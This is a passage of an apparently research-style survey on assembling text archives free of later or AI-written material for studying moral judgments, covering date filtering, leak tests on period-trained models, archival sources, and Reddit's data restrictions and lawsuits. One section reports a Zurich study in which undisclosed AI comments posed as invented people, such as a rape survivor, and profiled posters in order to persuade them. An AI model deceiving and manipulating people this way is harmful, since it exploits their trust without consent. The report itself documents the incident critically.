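Some collections have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840, using open collections that often give only a dynasty. For the first attempt, a program assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of reign names ending with the emperor of 1840, it ranked the first character of the next emperor's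 name as the most probable continuation, which suggests that later text had entered the training data.

For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model label each book from its title, category and first 160 characters. Liu left out modern critical editions and any books that the model labeled as too late or could not date. The model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the collection. A maker of a moral archive could use AI to sort old text in the same way, although the sorting might still favor some kinds of writing over others.

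### Removing later material

Copies of old texts can contain newer material. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, donors' notes, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits. For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that used short runs of words to identify and reject documents that looked too modern for 1930. They also found that newer AI-based scanning software tends to insert modern facts when transcribing old pages. An archive of nineteenth-century sermons could pick up AI influence this way even if every sermon were dated correctly.

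*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes removing later text while assembling about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. Kocur began with a list of words that should not appear before 1919, but checking it against genuine old text ruled out many of them. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and the phrase "Polish people's republic" appeared in political agitation of 1905–07, decades before the communist state of that name. Dates could also mislead. One loan agreement from 1908 mentioned 1968, the year of its last payment, and scanning software had turned 1289 into 1989 in an encyclopedia.

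Under the final rules, a word such as "Gestapo" was enough to exclude a document, but a weaker sign, such as "computer," counted only if the spelling was also modern. A separate check of where the scans came from found 13 scans from lending collections of modern, copyrighted editions, none of which had been flagged by the catalog's date field. In all, Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.47 percent of the collection by size.

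With a cutoff of November 2022, a collector could use this method to test markers of later text, such as "ChatGPT," phrases in which a chatbot refuses a request, and words that chatbots overuse. The collector would count each marker in archived copies from before 2019, where every hit is a false alarm. "Delve" would fail as a marker on its own, because people used it long before chatbots did. "GPT-3" would also fail, because an op-ed from 2021, before the cutoff, could discuss it.

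A collector also needs to check the cleaned collection for markers of later text that the cleaning rules did not use. In Liu's second collection, most of the words that the rules targeted had disappeared, but Liu observes that this only confirms that the rules ran. A search for different markers found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four whole books that probably date from after the cutoff, and 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. Liu published a list of these leftovers and marked the affected files.

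Kocur likewise reports that between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the collection may be later text, much of it newer translations of older works. Translations will be a growing problem for moral archives. If someone used a chatbot to translate an 1890 sermon in 2025, the wording would be at least partly the chatbot's, even though the ideas are the preacher's.

### Testing a model for leaks

Searching the training text finds only what the collector thought to look for. A model trained on the text offers a second test, because it should predict events described in the text more easily than events that were not.

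TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues trained it on about 2.6 passes through their 54 billion tokens, dated 1700 to 1913. They gave it short descriptions of historical events, each followed by the year, and measured how improbable it found the words. The measure is

bits per byte = *L* / (ln 2 × *b*),

where *L* is the usual training penalty, −ln *p*, added up over the tokens in the description and year, and *b* is their length in bytes. Dividing by ln 2 converts the sum to bits, and dividing by length allows fair comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently. A higher score means that the model found the event more surprising.

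TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.235 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. For a 100-byte description, the difference is 37 bits, so the model gave the later event roughly a hundred billion times less probability. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, went from 1.138 to 1.605. A modern model's score stayed fairly flat across the centuries. Levine and colleagues ran a similar test on talkie with nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature and found that surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

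Date filtering mostly works, but the surprise test is too coarse to find a small leak or locate the cutoff exactly. Liu trained two small models on the same text, except that one also had later court records and some later books, which added 2.7 percent. The two models' scores separated for events of the 1820s, where the added records began, although the nominal cutoff was 1840. The chronicle of the reign that began in 1821 was not finished until 1856, so a collection ending in 1840 had little about the previous two decades. A moral archive that ends in November 2022 will have a similar gap, because people often write about a divorce or a war years afterward.

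Luo and colleagues also tested recall. They took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, removed those whose descriptions contained a year, and kept 1,744 that a modern model could explain correctly. They then asked each vintage model what each event was and when it happened. The strict standard required the right year and a correct fact that wasn't in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the fact. The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled.

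| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before tuning | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Talkie, tuned for conversation | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, before tuning | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Low scores on events after the cutoff may understate how much later text leaked in. TypewriterLM could recall only 6.2 percent of the events that its training text was supposed to cover. If it recalls leaked events no better, its training text may contain about 16 later events for each one it answers correctly. Talkie scored 0.0 on the strict test, yet when Levine and colleagues asked who was president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It could also give details of the Second World War, the United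 Nations and the division of Germany.

In Liu's results, likewise, a search of the Chinese model's training text found late material that none of the tests on the finished model would have revealed. A collector should therefore both search the text and test the model, and should treat a clean result from the model as weak evidence that the text contains no late material.

### Leaks through later training

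A model trained only on old books continues text rather than answering questions. Developers usually teach it to answer by tuning it on examples of good answers, but text from 1930 contains no conversations with a chatbot to use as examples. Levine and colleagues started with books that already had a suitable form, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give more of the kind Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

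Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. After the training, a smaller version answered in listicles. This is a serious problem for moral data because a judge that rewards helpful, balanced answers may also reward modern ideas of tact and fairness. Someone who trained a model on an archive containing no later text and then tuned it this way could no longer attribute the model's moral judgments to the archive.

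Luo and colleagues restricted the wording instead. They accepted an answer for TypewriterLM's tuning only if every word came from a particular passage published before 1913 or from a short list of function words such as "the." The tuned model was still usable. In a comparison on 376 suitable prompts, a judge preferred one version of TypewriterLM to a rival vintage model 46.5 percent of the time, although the rival had learned from freely written modern answers.

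But modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped choose which answers to keep. A rule about vocabulary can't prevent bias in that choice. If the judge chose passages that recommend mercy over passages that recommend flogging, the overall morality would be too modern even though every word was authentic.

### Looking for leaked values

Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913 and that their tests would not show it. Leaked values are harder to recognize than leaked facts because they rarely have a date. Many people argued for women's suffrage and against flogging before 1913, so a model that expresses these views may simply have learned them from writing of that time. A leak would appear as a shift in how likely the model is to express such views, relative to how common they were in its period.

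Researchers can adapt the surprise test to look for a shift in a model's values. They start with a dilemma that people discussed both before and after the cutoff, such as whether a schoolmaster should cane a boy for lying. They then write two verdicts of similar length in the language of the period, one typical of the years before the cutoff and the other more common later. The score is the bits per byte of the later verdict minus the bits per byte of the earlier one. If the score falls across many dilemmas, the model has moved toward later values.

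The score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A researcher could follow Liu's example and train several small models on the same old text, keeping one as free of later text as possible and adding known amounts of later moral writing to the others, say 0.1, 1 and 3 percent. If adding 1 percent doesn't change the score, the test can't rule out a leak of that size. Such experiments don't have to be expensive: each of Liu's small models took about four hours on one chip, and Kocur trained three, the largest with 349 million parameters, for about $104. Giving a model the same dilemmas before and after tuning would show how much of any shift came from the tuning.

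Historians should write or check the verdicts, because modern models overstate how different the past was. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent earlier periods, found that recent ones imitate the style of a given year closely but exaggerate how much its social norms differed from ours, for instance by making women in nineteenth-century fiction too pious. If the standard for 1913 were exaggerated in this way, an uncontaminated model would look too modern.

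The same design would work for an archive that ends in November 2022. The paired verdicts would come from forum replies saved before 2019 and from chatbots' answers to the same dilemmas. The small models would receive known amounts of chatbot advice. This test would be harder because the chatbots learned much of their advice from forums like these.

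## Using older books and archival records

Books, court reports, parliamentary debates and private papers from before the computer age are the best protected from AI influence, because no model existed that could have shaped them. They also contain kinds of moral writing that are scarce online, such as long arguments. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, with about 242 billion tokens of text. Volumes in the scanned collection average 367 pages, enough for a writer to state a position, answer the obvious objections and deal with the replies.

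Older text also preserves senses of moral words that are now rare. In Jane Austen's novels, "candour" often means a willingness to think well of other people. A model trained only on recent text would have few examples of the word in that sense, and people now rarely name the virtue at all.

Old records also preserve dissenting views from before they became widely accepted. On May 20, 1867, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a member of Parliament, moved to replace "man" with "person" in a bill that extended the vote. *‘The only really important public service I performed’* (Rix, 2025) explains that this gave MPs their first chance to vote on women's suffrage. According to UK Parliament's *John Stuart Mill Amendment*, Mill lost by 194 votes to 73, but supporters brought new bills almost every year from 1870, and by 1928 all women could vote. (History of Parliament's *‘The first humble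 beginnings of an agitation’* (2025) gives the result as 196 to 75, probably because it includes the two tellers on each side.) The 1867 debate records the argument that later prevailed, made when almost three quarters of the members who voted rejected it. A survey today would find broad agreement with Mill, but few respondents could explain how people came to be persuaded.

### What each kind of record captures

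| Record | What it captures well | Main weakness as moral data |
|---|---|---|
| Library books | Sustained argument and the principles behind a verdict | The authors had education, time and a publisher |
| Parliamentary debates | Opposing cases on one question, with a date and a vote | Speakers wanted to win, and few people could sit in Parliament |
| Old Bailey trials | How witnesses and defendants explained ordinary conduct | Reporters shortened the testimony, and every case concerns an alleged crime |
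| Etiquette manuals | Detailed rules for small matters such as visits and apologies | They describe approved behavior, which may differ from actual behavior |
| Sermons | Religious teaching applied to a congregation's daily life | The congregation's own views rarely appear |
| Letters | Private doubts, quarrels and advice to one person | They survive mainly where somebody had a reason to keep them |

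The suffrage debate shows why a collector needs more than one kind of source. *John Stuart Mill speaks in Parliament in favour of female suffrage*, in the Journal of Liberal History, reprints a passage in which Mill appealed to the old principle that taxation and representation should go together and asked, "Do not women pay taxes?" The satirical magazine Punch summarized the same speech for its "Ladies" with mock gallantry, offering them Mill's arguments as weapons "elegantly polished." Its tone is evidence that educated men could treat the question as a joke, which is hard to learn from the formal arguments.

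Women could not speak in the House of Commons, so they relied on men to present their views there. The website Suffrage and the Media recounts that John Stuart Mill's stepdaughter, Helen Taylor, first drafted an 1866 petition, which Mill agreed to present if it attracted at least 100 signatures. Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the parliamentary record for May 4, 1870, shows Jacob Bright moving a bill to give women the vote. That July, the Manchester National Society for Women's Suffrage Journal, edited by Lydia Becker, printed a full report of a later debate on the bill with commentary. Someone who collected only the parliamentary record would have the men's speeches but not Becker's response.

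Trial reports include people who seldom wrote anything. According to Teesside University's *The Proceedings of the Old Bailey Online*, the published accounts from London's central criminal court cover 197,745 trials between 1674 and 1913, in 127 million words. Connected Histories' *The Proceedings of the Old Bailey Online, 1674-1913* calls them the largest body of historical texts about the lives of non-elite people ever published. The reports began as cheap reading for a popular audience, but by the nineteenth century their readers were mostly lawyers and officials. Historians have long known that the reporters compressed the trials, and some now argue that the reports' omissions and occasional distortions gave readers a partial picture of justice. A maid's explanation for keeping a purse she had found may therefore be in her own words or the reporter's, and a missing explanation doesn't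 mean she gave none.

Etiquette manuals are useful because they set out the official standard of behavior in detail. *Chronologic* proposes an experiment in which a researcher takes a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and uses a model to estimate how probable the same statement would be in other years, countries and genres. This might show, for instance, that novels accepted as normal some behavior that the manuals condemned. None of the models the paper tested was accurate enough for the experiment.

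### Who is missing

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out that surviving text overrepresents literate people with ties to institutions. The bias can grow as archives choose which papers to keep, libraries choose which to scan, and software reads some pages better than others. The poor, most women, colonized peoples and anyone who could not write appear largely in other people's descriptions, if at all.

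A collector who seeks out varied sources can still end up with little variety. Harvard's books make up 97.7 percent of the training text that Luo and colleagues assembled for TypewriterLM, with about 1,350 tokens for every one from the Old Bailey. The collection of pamphlets from the American Revolution has only 80,000 tokens, about as many as a short novel. The corpus leans toward American and British writing, and Luo and colleagues did not test how a different mix would change the model.

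About 60 percent of the volumes in the Harvard collection are dated between 1820 and 1920, and English, German and French account for three quarters of the tokens. Law makes up 13 percent of the volumes, and philosophy, psychology and religion together make up 12 percent. These subject labels are weak evidence of how much moral argument the books contain, because Cargnelutti and colleagues had a program assign them from catalog details such as title and author, without using the books' text.

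A single institution can also determine which parts of a country's press end up in a collection. The Jagiellonian Library in Kraków supplied 78.6 percent of the text in Kocur's Polish collection. Poland's national library has the best newspapers of the period, but they are missing because its server blocked access to the scanned text when Kocur was collecting.

A deliberate search can recover some missing voices. *Chronologic* based its test questions on a random selection of Harvard's books, to which it added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Madras, Dublin, Peking and Tokyo. One question asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A commission of the colonial government wrote in 1882 that his advocacy had been decisive. Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian,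 replied in 1922 that the Hindu College had existed long before Macaulay wrote his famous memorandum. Someone who had only the commission's report could easily mistake it for the general view of the time. But Basu was also highly educated, and *Chronologic* acknowledges that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites.

### What scanning errors cost

Training a model on old print requires turning page images into text, which can introduce errors. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by training models on several transcriptions of the same pre-1931 works. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple cleaning rules raised this to about 70 percent. The tests measured general ability, so they don't show how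 much moral content the errors destroyed.

Scanning errors that scramble the layout of a text do more damage than misread characters. Kocur drew 20 short passages from the Polish collection to correct by hand. In 11 of them, the scanning software had misread only 0.68 percent of the characters, which a reader would hardly notice. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved two columns line by line, brought in fragments of neighboring articles, or cut clauses off in the middle. Such errors are especially harmful in moral text. If a newspaper printed a letter in favor of flogging beside a letter against it, the scanned version could look like the work of one confused writer.

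Modern AI transcribers make fewer errors, but their errors are harder to notice. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a recognizer that closely follows the shapes on the page with a general model that also reads images. The recognizer's mistakes may spread along a damaged line, but they usually look like mistakes. The general model tends to produce plausible language and may silently modernize what it reads. If it replaced Austen's "candour" with "kindness," the sentence would still make sense. A careful collector therefore keeps the page images, records which program transcribed them, and has people check a sample of the text against the images. Cargnelutti and colleagues supply the original scanned text alongside their cleaned version, so users can see what changed.

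### What old text teaches a model about morals

Yakura and colleagues compared the moral verdicts of talkie, the model with a 1930 cutoff, with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They started with about 420 survey questions, mostly from old Gallup polls, and 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. They kept questions that asked for a moral evaluation rather than a fact and that made sense both in 1930 and today. From the 41 that remained, they chose eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey. The topics included contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage, euthanasia and married women's paid work.

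The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral words, such as one about a wife who takes a job even though her husband can support the household. Each model completed each sentence 25 times with a verdict and a reason, and the researchers generally used the side it took most often. The models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's chosen answer on interracial marriage, for example, called it unsuccessful because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage."

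The figure of ten out of twelve overstates how much the models disagree about morality in general, because all the questions were about contested matters. The candidate questions from the General Social Survey were those on which public opinion had moved most within each subject. The researchers also made GPT-5.5 choose a side, because in 94 of 300 early attempts it had commented on the question instead of taking a position.

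They also compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available results for the eight Gallup questions, and five matched. When they left out abortion, because the 1962 poll had asked about a specific case, five of seven matched. Coin tosses would match at least five of eight polls 36 percent of the time, so this is very weak evidence that talkie reflects public opinion. It isn't strong evidence against talkie either, because the polls date from 1935 or later and opinion may have changed by then.

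The main experiment tested whether chatting with such a model changes how people see the past. Many people believe that morals have declined. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert called this decline an illusion in 2023, because people's ratings of their contemporaries' morals have stayed fairly stable over decades of surveys. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to either talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5 (119 people). Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. They then chatted with their model, tried to predict its answers to four of the twelve questions, chatted again and repeated the ratings.

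In the talkie group, the average rating for people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while the rating for people today did not change significantly. Today's rating minus the past rating went from −0.80 to 0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, this difference moved only from −0.61 to −0.54. The two groups' changes differed by 0.79 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 1.15. There was little sign that talkie made people reconsider their own values.

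Random assignment shows that the choice of model caused the difference, but not that talkie's cutoff date did. Talkie is much smaller than GPT-5.5, writes in a different style and was trained differently, and its users knew it was a model of the past. Levine and colleagues have built a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and training budget but trained on web text, and a comparison with that model would remove several of these confounds. It is also unclear how much modern tuning the model used by participants had received. One appendix describes the 1930 model as having no instruction tuning, while another refers to an instruction-tuned version that Claude's judgments had helped shape.

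The participants also spent much of their time asking talkie about race, women's rights and homosexuality, and then rated how much people had valued kindness and honesty. They may have given the whole period lower ratings because of its views on those subjects. The researchers took the second ratings within minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. The study is good evidence that a model trained on old text can change how people see the past, but it did not test whether their new view is more accurate.

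*Chronologic* tests accuracy more directly, with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, because people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now. One form of the test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to an authentic answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best on this form overall, but when the answers were passages written for a particular social setting, it was right only 24.9 percent of the time, against 13.6 percent for its modern twin. Guessing would score roughly 12.5 to 25 percent, since each question has three to seven wrong answers.

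In the other form of the test, models write their own answers and Claude compares them with passages from the period. GPT-5.6 had the best score for writing in a specified setting, 71.7 on a scale where authentic passages average 90, while the tuned version of talkie scored 32.9. A modern model can usually write a more convincing imitation than a model trained only on old text. But its imitations still exaggerate how different the past was, so a collector who wants to know a Quaker magazine's position on a war should read the magazine rather than an imitation.

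Models trained on old text also reproduce its prejudices. When Kocur gave two of the Polish models the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia," both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller one produced the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented contradictory numbers for the Jewish population. Liu warns that the classical Chinese model repeats its sources' offensive views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

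Kocur's prompt was very likely to produce such a reply, so Kocur also tried 2,577 neutral openings on the larger model. About 12.4 percent of the continuations (320) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. At that rate, a little over 1 percent of neutral openings would lead to a prejudiced passage, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be less than half or more than double that. Automatic screening would not settle the matter, because when five modern models judged an earlier set of 301 passages, the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

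### Weighting two texts from 1850 and one from 2015

Suppose a collector has an abolitionist tract from 1850 with 40,000 tokens and a defense of slavery from the same year with 120,000. The third text is an 8,000-token forum thread from 2015, in which 40 people discuss whether a family should give up land that its ancestors farmed with enslaved labor. The right weights depend on the use, and one reasonable set is this:

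| Use | Abolitionist tract | Defense of slavery | Forum thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training text | Four passes | One pass, labeled with its date, place and purpose | Four passes |
| Examples of good answers | Include its best arguments | Exclude | Include well-reasoned replies |
| Evidence of independent judgment in 1850 | One judgment | One judgment | None |
| Evidence of independent judgment in 2015 | None | None | About 14 judgments |
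| Baseline for change since chatbots | None | None | Full weight |
| Baseline for change since 1850 | Full weight | Full weight | None |

If the collector pooled the texts for training, the defense of slavery would supply 71 percent of the tokens because it is the longest. With the passes in the table, it supplies 38 percent, the tract 51 percent and the thread 10 percent. Four passes are few enough that the repeated text is still nearly as useful as new text. The defense belongs in the general training text because the abolitionist was answering arguments like it, and a model should be able to recognize those arguments when somebody applies them to another group. The label may help the model associate the views with a slaveholder of 1850 rather than with people in general. There is some evidence that such descriptions matter. When *Chronologic* gave GPT-5.4 the wrong contexts, the model's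 score for writing in a specified setting fell from 68.0 to 54.3. But that experiment changed the prompts of a finished model, so it doesn't show that labels work as well in training.

Surviving texts underrepresent opposition to slavery, which is a reason to give antislavery texts more weight, despite the obvious objection that this favors the side that won. The 1850 census counted about 3.2 million enslaved people in an American population of 23.2 million, and several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read. Suppose the surviving texts divide evenly over slavery and fairly represent everyone else. If nearly all enslaved people opposed slavery, total opposition was about 57 percent, not 50. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments also support the weighting, because they exclude people who stand to gain from the answer, as slaveholders did. Neither reason determines an exact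 number of passes, so the collector should publish the weights and let others change them.

Each book from 1850 counts once as evidence of independent judgment. The collector should look for reprints, since Cargnelutti and colleagues found 41,366 likely near-duplicates in the Harvard collection. In a thread with 40 participants, people read one another's replies, so their judgments may not be independent. If those judgments have an average correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to 40/2.95, or about 14, independent ones.

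A baseline comparison should match the thread with recent threads from the same forum, and the books from 1850 with modern books or pamphlets. For this comparison, the defense of slavery has to keep its original wording, including its racism, because a cleaned-up version would make the morals of 1850 look closer to today's than they were.

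## Getting access to forum archives of everyday moral discussion

Online forums contain hundreds of thousands of cases in which an ordinary person describes a minor quarrel and dozens of strangers explain who was at fault. Many date from before ChatGPT, and books and court records preserve few like them. The best-known moral forums are on Reddit, which has restricted who may copy their posts since 2023. Anyone collecting this material now has to deal with contracts, lawsuits and the writers' privacy.

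### What the forums record

On r/AmItheAsshole, a poster describes a dispute and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with a short code, usually followed by their reasons. The code means that the poster, the other person, everyone, or nobody is at fault, or that the commenter needs more information. After 18 hours, the forum labels the post with the code from the most popular comment.

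Moral psychologists have mostly studied invented cases, often extreme ones such as murder or incest. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) used 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from r/AmItheAsshole to find out what people worry about in ordinary life. They sorted the posts into 29 overlapping types. In 44 percent of posts, someone had done something that a friend, relative or partner disapproved of, and in 24 percent someone had failed to do what the other person expected. Commenters were harshest about dishonesty. The posts also cover situations psychologists have seldom studied, such as telling a hurtful truth (14 percent) or having a feeling one perhaps shouldn't have (13 percent).

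On the forum r/changemyview, a poster states an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a symbol called a delta to any comment that changed their mind and explains why it did. The forum therefore records which arguments led people to give up a view, which surveys rarely do. Chenhao Tan and colleagues used more than 18,000 of these discussions, from 2013 to 2015, in *Winning Arguments* (2016).

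### Datasets from the years of open access

Researchers built several collections while copying Reddit was easy. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) used data from Pushshift, an independent service that copied Reddit posts and comments and gave them to researchers. The *Scruples* collection contains 32,766 anecdotes from November 2018 to April 2019, with 626,714 verdicts.

Some of their methods are worth copying. People on the forum often edit their stories after criticism, so the researchers recovered the original wording from a copy that a bot had left in the comments, and dropped any post without one. They counted only direct replies to the post, since people who reply to another comment are more likely to be echoing or disputing it. They also discarded deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts. Of 625 sampled posts they checked by hand, 56 percent were unusable,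 so a forum contains much less moral data than its raw number of posts suggests.

In one part of the collection, 54 percent of individual verdicts blamed the other person and 30 percent blamed the poster. The mean number of verdicts per anecdote is 19, but the median is only eight, because a few popular stories attracted thousands. In one anecdote, a man shut the door on a salesperson after saying he wasn't interested, and all seven commenters blamed the salesperson. Their agreement doesn't prove that nearly everyone on the forum held that view. If only 65 percent did, seven independent commenters would still all blame the salesperson about 5 percent of the time, and commenters who had read one another's replies might do so more often.

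For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues took about 104,000 short situations from two Reddit forums (r/AmItheAsshole and one for confessions), the "Dear Abby" advice column and a set of simple stories. Paid workers then wrote about 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, for example that it is rude to make a lot of noise early in the morning. Because the moral judgments came from these workers, Scruples is a better source for what Reddit users thought.

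Neither group is representative of people in general. Yudkin and colleagues report that 44 percent of Reddit's users were between 18 and 29, and the forum attracts people who enjoy passing judgment. The forum's name may also lead commenters to judge the poster's character instead of the act. In a follow-up survey, 510 people chosen to match the American population described similar dilemmas. This is good evidence that the forum's dilemmas are typical of American life, but much weaker evidence that its verdicts are typical too. Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

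### How Reddit closed its archive

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its data interface, which lets other companies' programs read the site. In May it cut off Pushshift, which it accused of breaking its terms, and later restored access only for forum moderators. The new price, 24 cents per 1,000 requests, took effect in July. Christian Selig, who made a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year, and shut the app down. Thousands of forums closed temporarily in protest, but Reddit kept the price.

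Reddit then began selling data that it used to give away. In early 2024 it licensed its data to Google for a reported $60 million a year, and in May it made a deal with OpenAI for an undisclosed sum. While preparing to sell shares that year, Reddit told investors it had signed data licenses worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years.

On June 4, 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, alleging that the company had copied posts without permission to train its models. In August, Reddit restricted the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, to copying only its homepage, without the discussions. Willison (2025), in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, quotes The Verge's report that Reddit had caught AI companies taking its data from the archive's copies. 9to5Mac pointed out that a year earlier Reddit had promised not to block good-faith users and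 had named the Internet Archive as one of them.

In October 2025, Reddit also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and several firms that sell scraped data. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026), Reddit alleges that Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi took its posts from Google's search results. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), wrote that he had expected another routine dispute over training data until he read the complaint.

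By late 2026 no court had decided whether Reddit's main accusations were true. Anthropic had tried to keep Reddit's lawsuit against it in federal court by arguing that the claims were really about copyright. Federal copyright law displaces a state claim that protects an equivalent right, unless the claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind. On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson found such an element in all five of Reddit's claims and sent the case back to a state court in San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains that one claim concerned Reddit's privacy promises to its users, which have nothing to do with the right to copy a text.

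Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that the judge's order described Anthropic as bound by Reddit's user agreement, but that she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. The ruling decides only which court will hear the claims. It still matters to anyone collecting forum archives, because fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defense against copyright claims but not against a claim for breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, thought Reddit avoided copyright claims because they "are harder to prove."

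In the other case, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's claims at the end of July 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. So a collector can't assume it is safe to buy Reddit posts from a scraping company or gather them from search results. Reddit was still shutting out the Internet Archive in April 2026, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The article also cites a count by Originality AI, an AI-detection startup, of 23 major news sites that blocked the Archive's crawler.

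### Why newer threads can't simply replace the old ones

Gathering new posts with permission could avoid these disputes over old ones, but many of the new stories may involve AI. In December 2025 a moderator of r/AmItheAsshole told WIRED that as much as half of what people post on Reddit may be written or reworked with AI. This estimate is an experienced person's impression. Nobody drew a random sample or checked the guesses against posts of known origin, and moderators spend much of their time on posts that readers have reported as suspicious. The figure also includes both stories that a chatbot invented and true ones whose grammar it corrected.

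Comments may contain much less AI writing than posts. The data in *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) included 1,258 Reddit comments from the autumn of 2026, and an AI detector flagged a negligible number of them. The forums named in the paper are about programming and anthropology, so moral forums could have more AI-written comments, and a detector for wording can miss ideas taken from a chatbot. Still, even a forum with many artificial stories could have mostly human verdicts.

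People can judge an invented story sincerely, as they can a psychologist's hypothetical case. But invented stories are poor evidence of which quarrels people have, and they may mislead anyone comparing verdicts over time. Suppose a poster in 2019 wrote, "I yelled at my sister and left," and a poster in 2026 asks a chatbot to tidy up a similar account. If the chatbot's version says, "I raised my voice after repeated interruptions," commenters may forgive the second poster more readily even though their standards haven't changed.

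Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview without disclosing it. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The team's draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, three to six times as often as human comments did. It also reported that no user had suggested that AI wrote them.

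The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers contacted them. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "improper and highly unethical," and the team decided not to publish. The moderators named the accounts they knew about, so a collector can remove those accounts' comments. The deltas awarded to them are harder to handle, because a person persuaded by a made-up survivor's story did change her mind, and may have repeated the argument elsewhere in her own words. The forum learned of these accounts only because the researchers came forward, which an advertiser or a political campaign would have little reason to do.

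### Who has a claim on the archive

Reddit's case for controlling access to its data is partly about money. It pays to run the site, and Google and OpenAI pay for the data, so it can reasonably object when a rival takes the same data for free. In its complaint against Anthropic, Reddit also argued that control protects its users, because licensees must connect to a system that tells them when someone deletes a post, while scrapers get no such notice. This argument would be more persuasive if Reddit shared the license fees with the people who wrote the posts. They keep the copyright in their writing, but the user agreement lets Reddit license it to others.

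Probably few people who posted about a miscarriage or an affair in 2017 expected their posts to help train a chatbot. The people they wrote about had not agreed even to the original post. A woman's account of her brother's drinking may identify him to anyone who knows the family, and he can't delete it. A person can be willing to tell a few thousand strangers something without wanting it kept permanently in a searchable collection, but researchers have sometimes treated public posts as free to use because anyone could read them.

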